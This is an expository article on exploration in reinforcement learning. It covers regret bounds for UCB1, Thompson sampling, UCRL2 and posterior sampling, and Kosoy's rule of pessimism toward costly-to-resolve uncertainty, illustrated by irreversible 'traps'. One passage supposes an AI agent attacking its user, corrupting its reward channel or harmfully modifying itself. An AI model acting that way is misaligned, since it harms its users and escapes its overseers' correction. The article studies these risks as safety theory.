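# Optimism and pessimism under uncertainty in reinforcement learning: when exploring is cheap, when it is ruinous, and how to tell

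## The problem: learning by acting when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It takes an action, observes the result and the reward, and adjusts what it does next, without being told the correct action. For example, a program can learn a board game by playing it and receiving a reward for each win.

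An agent can often find out what an action does only by taking it, so to learn it must sometimes take actions whose results it does not know. This exploration competes with exploitation, which means doing whatever has earned the most reward so far. A well-known way to balance the two is optimism, in which the agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with its data were true. If that hypothesis is false, the agent receives less reward than it expected and drops the hypothesis. Under pessimism, the agent acts as if the least favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible were true. It therefore avoids actions that might turn out badly, and may never discover that some of them would have turned out well.

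Whether optimism or pessimism serves the agent better depends largely on how much harm a mistake can do. A diner who tries a new restaurant risks one bad dinner, while someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom risks fatal poisoning. A rule of being optimistic about every untried option treats these cases alike. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, has proposed a rule that would treat them differently. Stating it properly requires a few definitions.

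### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model of learning by acting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. At each step, the agent pulls one of several arms and sees its reward. Each arm's rewards are random, with a fixed average that the agent does not know. Suppose arm A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2. A looks better, but two pulls are little evidence about B, and the only way to get more is to pull B and forgo whatever A would have paid. Pulling an arm does not change the machine, so however badly a pull turns out, the agent has the same arms to choose from on the next step.

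A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that last assumption. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent chooses an action *a*. The state and action determine the reward, r(s,a), and the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

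A delivery robot's state might consist of its position and battery charge. Most of its errors lead to a detour, but if it drives down a flight of stairs, none of its actions can get it back up. An MDP, unlike a bandit, can therefore contain a trap, which is an action or state after which the best achievable long-run reward is permanently lower.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that already knows its MDP only needs a policy that assigns an action to each state. A learning agent needs a policy that assigns an action to each possible history of states, actions and rewards, because the history contains everything it has learned about its environment.

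### Value, discounting and patience

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with every step of delay. The value of a policy is the expectation of

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The factor 1 − γ in front is a matter of convenience: with it, a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5 whatever γ may be. One can think of γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, in which case it lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. That makes 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The cut-off is a soft one. At γ = 0.99 about 37 per cent of the total weight still falls on rewards after the hundredth step.

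Some theorists prefer a fixed time horizon T and add up the rewards of the first T steps without discounting. The choice matters little here. An agent is patient if its γ is close to 1 or its T is large.

As an agent becomes more patient, a temporary loss matters less to it, but a permanent loss matters just as much. An agent that loses 0.5 only on the first step lowers its value by 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and by 0.0005 when γ = 0.999. An agent that loses 0.5 on every step lowers its value by 0.5 at any γ.

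### Prior, posterior and regret

A learning agent does not know which MDP it is in. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty with a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of a possible environment, and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

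An arm might pay out either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, with a prior probability of one half for each rate. One payout gives the two hypotheses weights of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the posterior probability of the 80 per cent rate is 0.8. A second payout in a row raises it to about 0.94. If the agent doesn't pull this arm, the probabilities don't change, unless the prior links this arm to others that the agent does pull.

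Regret measures how well an agent learns by how much reward it loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best policy for the true environment. Suppose that two arms give average rewards of 0.7 and 0.4. The best policy always pulls the better arm, so an agent that pulls the worse arm 20 times in 1,000 steps has an expected regret of 20 × 0.3 = 6, or 0.006 per step. No learner can be sure of matching the best policy from the start, because it has to find out which arm is better. Theorists want to know whether regret per step goes to zero as the horizon grows. A regret bound is a proof that an algorithm's regret stays below a stated amount.

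Regret against the true environment is a different number for each environment that might be the true one. One can ask for a bound on the worst of these numbers, or one can average them. Bayesian regret is the average, with the prior supplying the weights:

Σ ζ(μ) · [V*(μ) − V^π(μ)].

Here ζ(μ) is the prior probability of environment μ, V*(μ) is the best value any policy could achieve there, and V^π(μ) is the value the agent's policy π achieves. An unlikely environment can contribute most of the sum. If a policy has a regret of 0.01 in an environment with prior probability 0.9, and of 0.3 in an environment with prior probability 0.1, its Bayesian regret is 0.009 + 0.03 = 0.039, more than three quarters of which comes from the unlikely environment. A prior is learnable if some policy's Bayesian regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, that is, as γ approaches 1.

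The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior, and therefore the lowest Bayesian regret. The expectation covers everything the agent may later observe and do, so an action's value includes the benefit of what the agent learns from it as well as the reward it brings.

### The lever example

These definitions conflict even in a very small environment. At each step, an agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, or pull a lever that nobody has tried. If it pulls the lever, then whatever it does afterwards, it receives 1 on that step and every later step with probability p, or 0 on all of those steps with probability 1 − p.

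As an MDP, this example has three states: a starting state, a state where every action gives a reward of 1, and a state where every action gives a reward of 0. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the good hypothesis, the lever leads from the starting state to the state with reward 1, and under the bad hypothesis it leads to the state with reward 0. The lever's effect is already fixed, and p is the agent's prior probability that the good hypothesis is true. If p were instead the chance that a pull leads to the state with reward 1 in a single known environment, expected rewards would be the same, but the agent would have nothing to learn. Regret would also have a different meaning, because even the best policy for the true environment would have to be chosen without knowing the outcome of the pull.

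The example is extreme because the agent can learn about the lever only by pulling it. The safe action provides no information about the lever, so the posterior is still p after a thousand safe steps. One pull removes all the uncertainty. The agent cannot test the lever gently or watch somebody else pull it.

In a bandit with the same numbers, the lever pays its 1 or 0 only on the step when the agent pulls it, and the safe action remains available afterwards. Under the bad hypothesis, the agent then loses 0.5 in reward once per pull, whereas in the lever example a single pull loses 0.5 on every step forever. In both cases, the agent starts with the same two options, the same p, and the same possible rewards for the first step.

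Some mistakes can be undone, but only slowly or with a large loss of reward. Kosoy calls these quasi-traps. Suppose that under the bad hypothesis the reward stays at 0 for 100 steps and then returns to 0.5, so a bad pull loses 50 in total. If an agent with a horizon of 100 steps makes a bad pull at the start, it loses as much as it would if the damage were permanent. With a horizon of 100,000 steps, the loss is only 0.1% of what the safe action would have earned.

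### Kosoy's rule

When Will Petillo interviewed Kosoy, she was an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund, after a career in software, mostly in computer vision. Her research programme, the Learning Theoretic Agenda, starts partly from classical reinforcement learning theory and looks for what that theory lacks as a general account of agents. She informally defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world, and uses those models to make long-term plans. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes her method as "desiderata-first" because she begins with precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, and only then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. Regret bounds and traps are part of the background to that method.

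She thinks theorists cannot understand long-term planning, and hence goal-directed intelligence, without understanding traps. She also considers traps central to the risk from AI, because an agent that even once attacks its user, corrupts the channel through which it receives reward, or modifies itself harmfully may be unable to reverse what it has done.

She set out the rule in a shortform comment on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. The comment dates from 2019 or later, because she cites AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing program that DeepMind presented in January 2019, as a modern system. She recommends "optimism in the face of cheap-to-resolve uncertainty" and pessimism where the uncertainty is "expensive-to-resolve". The phrase adapts "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a slogan long used by theorists of bandits and reinforcement learning. Her case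 for the change involves three claims, some more secure than others.

One claim is that optimism works because an agent that is too optimistic receives less reward than it expected, and so discovers its error. Kosoy cites upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms as an explicit use of optimism, since they rate each arm by the highest average reward that is still plausible given its record. She considers optimism implicit in Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts optimally for it for a while. Theorists have supported the claim by proving regret bounds for both kinds of algorithm, in bandits and in MDPs without traps.

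The lever example is enough to support her claim that optimism "fails miserably" where there are traps. An optimist pulls the lever however small p is, unless it has ruled out the good hypothesis. If the lever is bad, the optimist learns this immediately, as expected from the argument for optimism, but can do nothing with the knowledge.

The remaining claim, which Kosoy offered as a conjecture, is that an agent would do well to group its uncertainties by how much reward it must expect to give up to resolve them. She acknowledged that an agent that follows this rule will not be Bayes-optimal, but added that "perhaps it is in some sense a good enough approximation". An approximation is useful because computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is intractable in general. But her wording leaves a great deal open, and she gave no theorem to support it.

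Kosoy arrived at the rule from a setting she calls the expanding safety envelope. The agent starts with actions it knows are safe, learns what it can from them, and adds other actions once the evidence shows that they are safe too. This supports the pessimistic half of the rule better than the optimistic half, because the agent chooses at random within the envelope, without favoring promising actions, and never accepts a small risk to gain information. The rule itself seems to permit some risks of that kind, as long as the potential loss is small. Kosoy did not specify how small, or explain how an agent should estimate what it could lose by settling a question before it has settled it. This is easy with the lever, because the agent knows beforehand that it will learn everything from one pull and how much it would lose from a bad one. In a larger environment, the agent would have to estimate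 the potential loss from exploring using the same incomplete knowledge that made it want to explore.

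## Optimism: why wrong guesses correct themselves

Kosoy's argument for optimism is that overestimates correct themselves. Underestimates can last forever, because an agent doesn't take an action it underrates and so gets no evidence of its mistake.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A greedy agent pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The agent then pulls the worse arm forever, because the better arm's average stays at 0 while the worse arm's average, which includes that first reward, always stays above 0. Over a million pulls, this case alone adds about 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 to the expected regret.

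An optimistic agent guards against this by adding an allowance for bad luck to every estimate. Many of its estimates are then too high, and it relies on experience to bring them down. This leads to low regret if four premises hold:

1. The optimistic estimate of the action the agent chooses is at least the true value of the best action.
2. If that estimate is too high, the agent observes the shortfall.
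3. Each such test costs a bounded amount of reward.
4. Afterwards, the agent can still do everything it could do before.

Premise 1 limits the agent's loss to its error about the action it takes. If the chosen action has an optimistic estimate of 0.7, the best action is worth at most 0.7. If the chosen action is really worth 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.2 on that step, the amount by which it overrated the action. By premise 2, every trial provides evidence about the chosen action, so the agent cannot keep overrating it for long. Premise 3 limits the loss from each trial, and premise 4 ensures that the loss doesn't continue after the trial ends.

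### UCB1

The best-known algorithm of this kind is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent pulls each arm once. After that, it always pulls the arm with the highest index, where the index of an arm is

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n).

Here x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls across all arms. The square root is the allowance for bad luck, usually called the bonus. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls other arms, so the agent never abandons an arm for good.

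In the previous section's example, arm A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2. With t = 12, the index of A is 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and the index of B is 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so UCB1 pulls B. Both indices are higher than any possible reward because the agent has too little data to rule anything out.

The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its expected value. For n rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is too low by more than an amount a is at most e^(−2na²), and the same limit applies to averages that are too high. Substituting the bonus for a gives a limit of t⁻⁴, where t is the total number of pulls, so after 100 pulls the probability is at most one in a hundred million.

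Auer and colleagues use this to limit how often the agent pulls an inferior arm. Let Δ be the gap between the true average of the best arm and that of the inferior one. If the agent pulls the inferior arm, at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best arm's observed average is too low by at least its bonus.
- The inferior arm's observed average is too high by at least its bonus.
- Twice the inferior arm's bonus is more than Δ.

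To see why, suppose that neither observed average is off by as much as its bonus. The best arm's index is then above its true value, and the inferior arm's index is less than its true value plus two bonuses. The inferior arm can win only if two bonuses are enough to cover the gap. They no longer are once the agent has pulled that arm 8 ln N / Δ² times, where N is the total number of pulls the agent will make. Large errors in the averages are so rare that, over any number of pulls, they add at most π²/3, or about 3.3, to the expected count. After rounding up, the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm is at most

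8 ln N / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of these pulls costs Δ, so multiplying by Δ and adding up over all inferior arms gives the bound on regret.

The proof uses all four premises. The best arm's index is almost never below its true value, which gives premise 1. The inferior arm's average settles near its true value while its bonus shrinks, which gives premise 2. Each pull of the inferior arm reduces the expected reward by Δ, which is at most 1, and this gives premise 3. Premise 4 is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a bandit, in which an arm has the same expected reward on every pull. Auer and colleagues note that an arm's rewards need not be independent, as long as the expected value of the next reward, given the earlier ones, never changes. The lever example breaks this condition because one bad pull of the lever lowers the safe action's reward from 0.5 to 0.

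For arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, Δ is 0.1. Over a million pulls, ln N is about 13.82, so the leading term is 8 × 13.82 / 0.01, or about 11,052. Adding the small constant gives a limit of about 11,057 expected pulls of the worse arm, so the agent's expected regret is at most about 1,106. The greedy agent's expected regret is at least 20,000. Over ten million pulls, UCB1's limit rises only to about 12,900 pulls of the worse arm, while the greedy agent's regret grows tenfold.

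The bound is loose. For these two arms, it exceeds the total number of pulls until N reaches about 7,000. In 1985, Lai and Robbins derived the minimum number of times any algorithm must pull an inferior arm in the long run. For arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 at these rates, their formula gives about 680 pulls in a million. Much of the difference comes from the width of the bonus and the method of proof. UCB2, a more complicated algorithm in the same 2002 paper, reduces the constant from 8 to almost ½ and the leading term to about 690. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) credits Garivier and Cappé with a similar improvement for simple UCB algorithms with a smaller bonus.

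An agent that pulls a random arm with probability ε, and otherwise the arm with the best average, can also achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with N if ε falls like 1/t. If ε is constant, regret grows in proportion to N. Auer and colleagues compared this kind of agent with optimistic ones on seven sets of arms, with 100 runs of 100,000 pulls for each set. The random explorer almost always did best when well tuned but much worse otherwise. Its guarantee also requires a lower limit on Δ, supplied in advance. UCB1 needs no such information, which in practice may be a better argument for it than its logarithmic regret.

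### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has no bonus. The agent starts with a prior over hypotheses and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, using the posterior probabilities.
2. Find the action that would be best if this hypothesis were true.
3. Take that action and observe the reward.
4. Update the posterior.

The agent therefore chooses each action with exactly the probability that, on its present evidence, this action is the best one.

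Suppose an agent using Thompson sampling knows that arm A gives an average reward of 0.5. It believes arm B gives a reward of 1 either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. At first it pulls B half the time. If B fails once, the posterior probability of the 80 per cent rate falls to 0.2, and B's expected reward falls to 0.32. An agent that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward would never pull B again, but the Thompson sampling agent still pulls it on one step in five. After a second failure, it pulls B on about one step in 17. If B is in fact the better arm, most of these pulls will succeed, and the posterior probability of the 80 per cent rate will rise again.

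A single draw can be pessimistic, so it isn't obvious that this is a form of optimism at all. The connection comes from Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. Write f(a) for the true average reward of arm a, A for the arm the agent chooses and A* for the best arm. Let U(a) be any upper confidence bound, such as UCB1's index. The expected regret of one step of Thompson sampling is then

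E[U(A) − f(A)] + E[f(A*) − U(A*)].

The proof uses the fact that, given what the agent has observed so far, A and A* have the same probability distribution, because the agent chooses each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being best. The expected values of U(A) and U(A*) are therefore equal, so adding one and subtracting the other leaves the total unchanged.

The difference U(A) − f(A) is how much the bound overestimates the chosen arm, and it shrinks as the agent collects data on that arm. The difference f(A*) − U(A*) is positive only if the confidence bound has failed for the best arm, which is rare with a good bound. UCB1 picks the arm with the highest U, so U(A) is never less than U(A*), and UCB1's regret therefore has an upper limit of the same form. In Thompson sampling, U(A) and U(A*) are equal on average, so premise 1 holds in that weaker sense.

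The example with arms A and B shows this on the first step. A's upper bound is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, so an explicit optimist chooses B and estimates its value at 0.8. Thompson sampling chooses each arm half the time, so the average upper bound of its choice is 0.65. The best arm is worth 0.8 if B is good and 0.5 if it isn't, which also averages 0.65.

The formula holds for every possible U, although the agent never computes one. Russo and Van Roy conclude that Thompson sampling performs as well as the best choice of confidence bounds would allow, whereas a UCB algorithm depends on the bounds its designer actually chose. For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that Bayesian regret over T steps is at most

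2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T))

when T is larger than K. With two arms and a million steps this comes to about 52,000, or 0.05 per step. It is much larger than UCB1's 1,106 because it assumes nothing about the gap between the arms and holds for any prior. Regret per step still goes to zero as T grows.

This guarantee is an average over the prior, so it depends on the prior being reasonable. If the prior is wrong, the agent's regret can exceed the guarantee by a factor equal to the largest ratio, across hypotheses, of the correct probability to the probability the agent gave. For example, if the agent gives some hypothesis a tenth of its correct probability, its regret could be ten times as large. If it gives a true hypothesis probability zero, it has no guarantee.

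### UCRL2 and the diameter

In an MDP, the agent has to be optimistic about both the rewards of its actions and the states they lead to. The UCRL2 algorithm, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), applies optimism to entire models of the environment. For every state and action, the agent records the average reward and how often each next state followed. It then considers every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to these records to be plausible. The permitted distance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The agent picks the plausible MDP in which some policy would achieve the highest average reward, and follows that policy.

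The agent can search the infinitely many plausible MDPs together by repeatedly computing the value of each state, as it would for a known MDP. In each round, it shifts as much probability as the records allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It keeps the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then computes a new one. The number of policy changes therefore grows only logarithmically with time. Jaksch and colleagues call the periods between changes episodes, but the environment does not reset between them.

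With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the diameter. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the best policy for doing so. If a delivery robot can get from any point in a building to any other within 60 steps on average, and its position is all that matters, D is at most 60. If one state cannot be reached from another, D is infinite.

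The bound shows how regret grows but is of little use for predicting its size. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.01, it allows an average regret of about 0.77 per step over a billion steps and just under 0.03 over a trillion.

The proof uses the diameter D to limit how much worse one state can be than another. From any state x, the agent can reach any other state y in at most D steps on average, and then act as if it had started there. Since no step gives a reward of more than 1, starting in x instead of y loses at most D in total reward on average, even over a long period. Premise 3 therefore holds because the loss from ending up in the wrong state is bounded, and premise 4 holds because the agent can always get back.

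The other two premises hold for the same reasons as in a bandit. The true MDP is almost always among the plausible ones, so the optimistic average reward is at least the best true average reward minus a small planning tolerance. If the agent overestimates an action, it observes lower rewards or arrives in worse states than its model predicts, and the set of plausible MDPs shrinks.

Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on D in the worst case. For sufficiently large S, A, D and T, any learning algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) on some MDP. Making the diameter ten times as large multiplies this lower bound by about three and UCRL2's upper bound by ten. They write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds, because an exploring agent may enter a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to leave it.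 D is large if the MDP contains a quasi-trap and infinite if it contains a trap.

An MDP can have an infinite diameter without containing a trap. A state that no policy can reach makes the diameter infinite but does no harm. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL algorithm, which followed UCRL2, allows for such states by replacing D with a smaller quantity. To get the full benefit, the agent must know an upper limit on that quantity in advance.

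### Posterior sampling and resets

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is Thompson sampling applied to MDPs. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave the first regret bound for it. PSRL divides time into episodes of a fixed length τ. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. If it drew a new MDP at every step, it might set out for a distant state and turn back halfway.

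The analysis resembles the one for bandits. Given the history, the sampled MDP and the true MDP have the same distribution, so the best achievable value in each has the same expectation. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) divides the agent's regret into two parts. The first, "regret from optimism", is the difference between these two best values, and it is zero on average. The second, regret from concentration, is the difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. The agent can learn about this second difference because it is following that policy.

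Osband and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret of PSRL is of order τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for any prior. This is UCRL2's bound with τ in place of D. The substitution is possible because each episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent did before, so a mistake can lose at most τ, the most reward that an episode can contain. The bound holds even if the true MDP is full of states that the agent cannot leave by its own actions, because the reset takes the agent out of them.

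The lever example becomes harmless under these conditions. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps and starts with the lever unpulled, and p = 0.5. If the lever is bad, the agent pulls it in one episode, loses 50, and never pulls it again. If the lever is good, the agent loses 50 in each episode in which it draws the bad hypothesis and leaves the lever alone. On average, this happens once before it draws the good hypothesis. Its expected regret is about 50 in either case, however many episodes follow.

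In simulations by Osband and colleagues, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2. They suggest that UCRL2 rules out too few models, since it treats each state and action separately and so allows for the largest plausible error in all of them at once. PSRL also takes less computation than many optimistic algorithms, because it finds the best policy for only one MDP at a time. Osband and colleagues note that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

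*Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2014) does not use fixed episodes. Its agent draws a new MDP each time it returns to its starting state. Gopalan and Mannor have to assume that, in the real environment, the agent will return under every policy that is optimal for some hypothesis in the prior. This means none of its possible mistakes can cut it off from its starting state. Nobody resets the environment, so the environment itself has to satisfy premise 4.

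### Optimism without the fourth premise

An optimistic agent can keep some guarantee even if its mistakes are permanent. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study agents that know only that the true environment belongs to some finite set. The environments need not be MDPs and may contain traps. In the deterministic version, the agent picks the hypothesis that allows the highest reward among those consistent with its history. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then picks again.

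Every contradiction removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the reward its hypothesis predicts. Since the true environment was also among the candidates, no other policy could earn more from that point on. The number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than a given amount is also bounded. With 10 hypotheses and γ = 0.99, it falls short by more than 1 per cent of the highest possible value on at most about 4,600 steps.

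This guarantee compares the agent with the best policy starting from the history it has already reached. After a bad pull of the lever, every policy earns 0, so the agent is optimal by this standard. But its regret against a policy that never pulled the lever is still 0.5 per step. The first two premises are enough for the agent to end up doing the best it still can. Low regret also requires that this be no worse than the best it could have done at the start.

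### Current uses

Optimism remains standard material. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents UCB1 with a slightly smaller bonus, √(3 ln t / 2n), and the same kind of proof. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) settle the long-open question of whether PSRL in its original form achieves the best possible regret without special assumptions about the prior. For K episodes of H steps each, they prove a bound of order √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when K is small. No algorithm can improve on this rate for every prior when rewards and transitions may depend on the step within the episode. In an MDP with 100 states, the leading term is about a tenth of what the 2013 bound gives. The proof assumes that the agent can sample from its posterior and plan exactly,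 and that every episode starts afresh.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. An episode is typically one response. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the next prompt starts without the earlier text. To encourage exploration, a developer can add a bonus to the score of answers the model has rarely produced, much as UCB1 favours arms with few pulls. The regret bounds for UCRL2 and PSRL guarantee little here because they grow with the number of states, which is enormous if a state is the text written so far.

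Each episode does start fresh, so a poor answer wastes only that episode and doesn't affect the next prompt. But the model's weights carry over, so a bonus that rewards the wrong thing can do lasting damage, although the developer can go back to a saved copy. Resets are less complete when the model uses tools during training. A developer can restore the files in a test environment before each episode, but cannot recall an email the model has sent to someone outside it.

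## Traps: why optimism fails when a mistake cannot be undone

An email that its sender cannot recall may do no lasting harm. Whether sending it was a trap depends on how much reward the sender can still earn, compared with what it could have earned if it had not sent the email.

### What counts as a trap

For a known MDP, let V*(s) be the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the highest value achievable when the first action is a. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is what the agent loses by taking a, even if it acts optimally afterwards. Action a is a trap in state s if this difference does not shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. A state is a trap if the agent could have avoided it and would have had a higher value, in the same limit, by doing so.

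Taking the limit excludes mistakes that are large but temporary. If an action lowers the agent's reward by 1,000 on one step and changes nothing else, the agent loses 1,000 × (1 − γ) in value, which is 10 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.001 at γ = 0.999999. The agent loses at most the same amount on a detour that takes 1,000 steps to return from, if it loses at most 1 on each step. Neither mistake is a trap, although the detour is a quasi-trap. Kosoy concedes that the notion becomes fuzzy for a fixed γ, where a trap can only mean an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

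A gamble that can end badly forever is not necessarily a trap either. Suppose the agent knows that pulling a lever leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.6, and to 0 forever otherwise. Pulling has a value of 0.6 and the safe action has a value of 0.5, so the agent should pull, despite the 40% chance of getting 0 forever. If the known probability of the good outcome were 0.4 instead, pulling would be a trap with a loss of 0.1.

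In the lever example, pulling is a trap under the bad hypothesis and the best action under the good one. Kosoy points out that whether there are traps therefore depends on which uncertainty we treat as the agent's ignorance and which as chance in the environment. If a fair coin inside the environment decided what the lever does, pulling and not pulling would both have a value of 0.5, so pulling would no longer be a trap.

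A bad state that no policy can avoid is not a trap, because no action makes it more likely. Kosoy's example is the heat death of the universe.

### Where the argument for optimism breaks down

Part of the argument for optimism still holds in the lever example. The optimistic agent values the lever at 1, which is at least the value of the best action, and a single pull shows whether that estimate was too high. But the example violates the argument's other two premises, that each test loses a bounded amount of reward and that the agent can still do everything afterwards that it could do before.

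A bandit regret bound limits the number of mistakes and multiplies that number by the loss from each. UCB1 could pull the worse arm up to 11,057 times in a million and still have low regret, because each pull lost only 0.1. A bad pull of the lever at the start of a million steps loses 500,000, so regret is large even if the agent makes only one such mistake.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling at the lever

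Suppose p = 0.01, so the lever is almost certainly bad. An optimist pulls it on the first step. Its regret is 0 if the lever is good and 0.5 if the lever is bad, so its Bayesian regret is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. An agent that never pulls has a Bayesian regret of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Thompson sampling looks more cautious, since it draws the good hypothesis only one time in a hundred. But a safe step teaches it nothing about the lever, so the posterior stays at 0.01 and the next draw carries the same risk. The probability that the agent has pulled the lever after n draws is

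1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This passes one half at the 69th draw and reaches 99.3 per cent at the 500th. In the bandit examples, Thompson sampling stopped pulling a bad arm because each failed pull lowered the arm's posterior probability of being good. Here, by the time the agent observes a failure, it has already suffered the whole loss.

To find the regret, suppose that the agent draws a new hypothesis on every step. It takes exactly n safe steps before pulling with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and the rewards from the pull onwards then carry a total weight of γⁿ. Summing over n gives an expected weight of

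G = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The regret is 0.5 × G if the lever is bad and 0.5 × (1 − G) if it is good. For p = 0.01, the Bayesian regrets are as follows.

| γ | Optimism | Thompson sampling | Never pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.495 | 0.451 | 0.005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.005 |

Thompson sampling does worse when the agent has a longer horizon, because the agent draws more hypotheses within that horizon and so pulls the lever early in it. Drawing a new hypothesis only once every 1/(1 − γ) steps helps a good deal, lowering the Bayesian regret to about 0.013 when γ is close to 1. The agent still pulls the lever eventually with probability 1, but usually so late that the loss is heavily discounted.

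### Heaven or Hell

No other way of exploring would remove the difficulty completely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

No policy can do well in both of the following worlds. In each, the reward is 1 on every step in heaven and 0 on every step in hell. Action A leads to heaven and action B to hell in world X, and the actions are swapped in world Y. Let q be the probability that a policy takes A on the first step. The agent has observed nothing yet, so q is the same in both worlds, and no later action changes the outcome. The policy's regret is 1 − q in X and q in Y. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least 0.5 in one of the worlds,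 whatever the value of γ.

Unlimited computing power would not change this, because the agent lacks information about which world it is in. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is 0.5 in both worlds, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

The lever example differs because the agent has a safe action it can take while it waits, but what it observes while waiting is the same whether the lever is good or bad. For any policy, let G again be the expected weight of the rewards from the pull onwards. The policy's regrets under the two hypotheses are 0.5 × G and 0.5 × (1 − G), which add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. Bayesian regret is the average of the two weighted by the prior, so it is at least half the smaller of p and 1 − p.

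### Priors that contain traps but are still learnable

Learnability allows the agent to use a different policy for each γ. But the lower limit on regret in the lever problem does not depend on γ, so the prior is unlearnable for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Regret can still be small under an unlearnable prior. At p = 0.01, an agent that never pulls the lever has a regret of only 0.005, but raising γ does not reduce it.

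A prior can be learnable even if its environments contain traps. An agent that is certain of its environment, and right, can have zero regret because it knows where the traps are. Kosoy also notes a less trivial case, in which the agent can explore in a way that it knows is safe and that guarantees it will learn enough about the irreversible steps.

Suppose the lever has a gauge. Reading the gauge takes one step, gives no reward and does no damage. It shows "good" or "bad", and each reading is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The agent takes an odd number n of readings, then pulls the lever if most of them were "good" and otherwise takes the safe action forever.

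Each reading costs at most 1 in reward. By the same Chernoff-Hoeffding bound that sets the bonus in UCB1, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.18n), and a wrong decision costs at most 0.5 per step. Under either hypothesis, the agent's regret is therefore at most

(1 − γ)n + 0.5e^(−0.18n).

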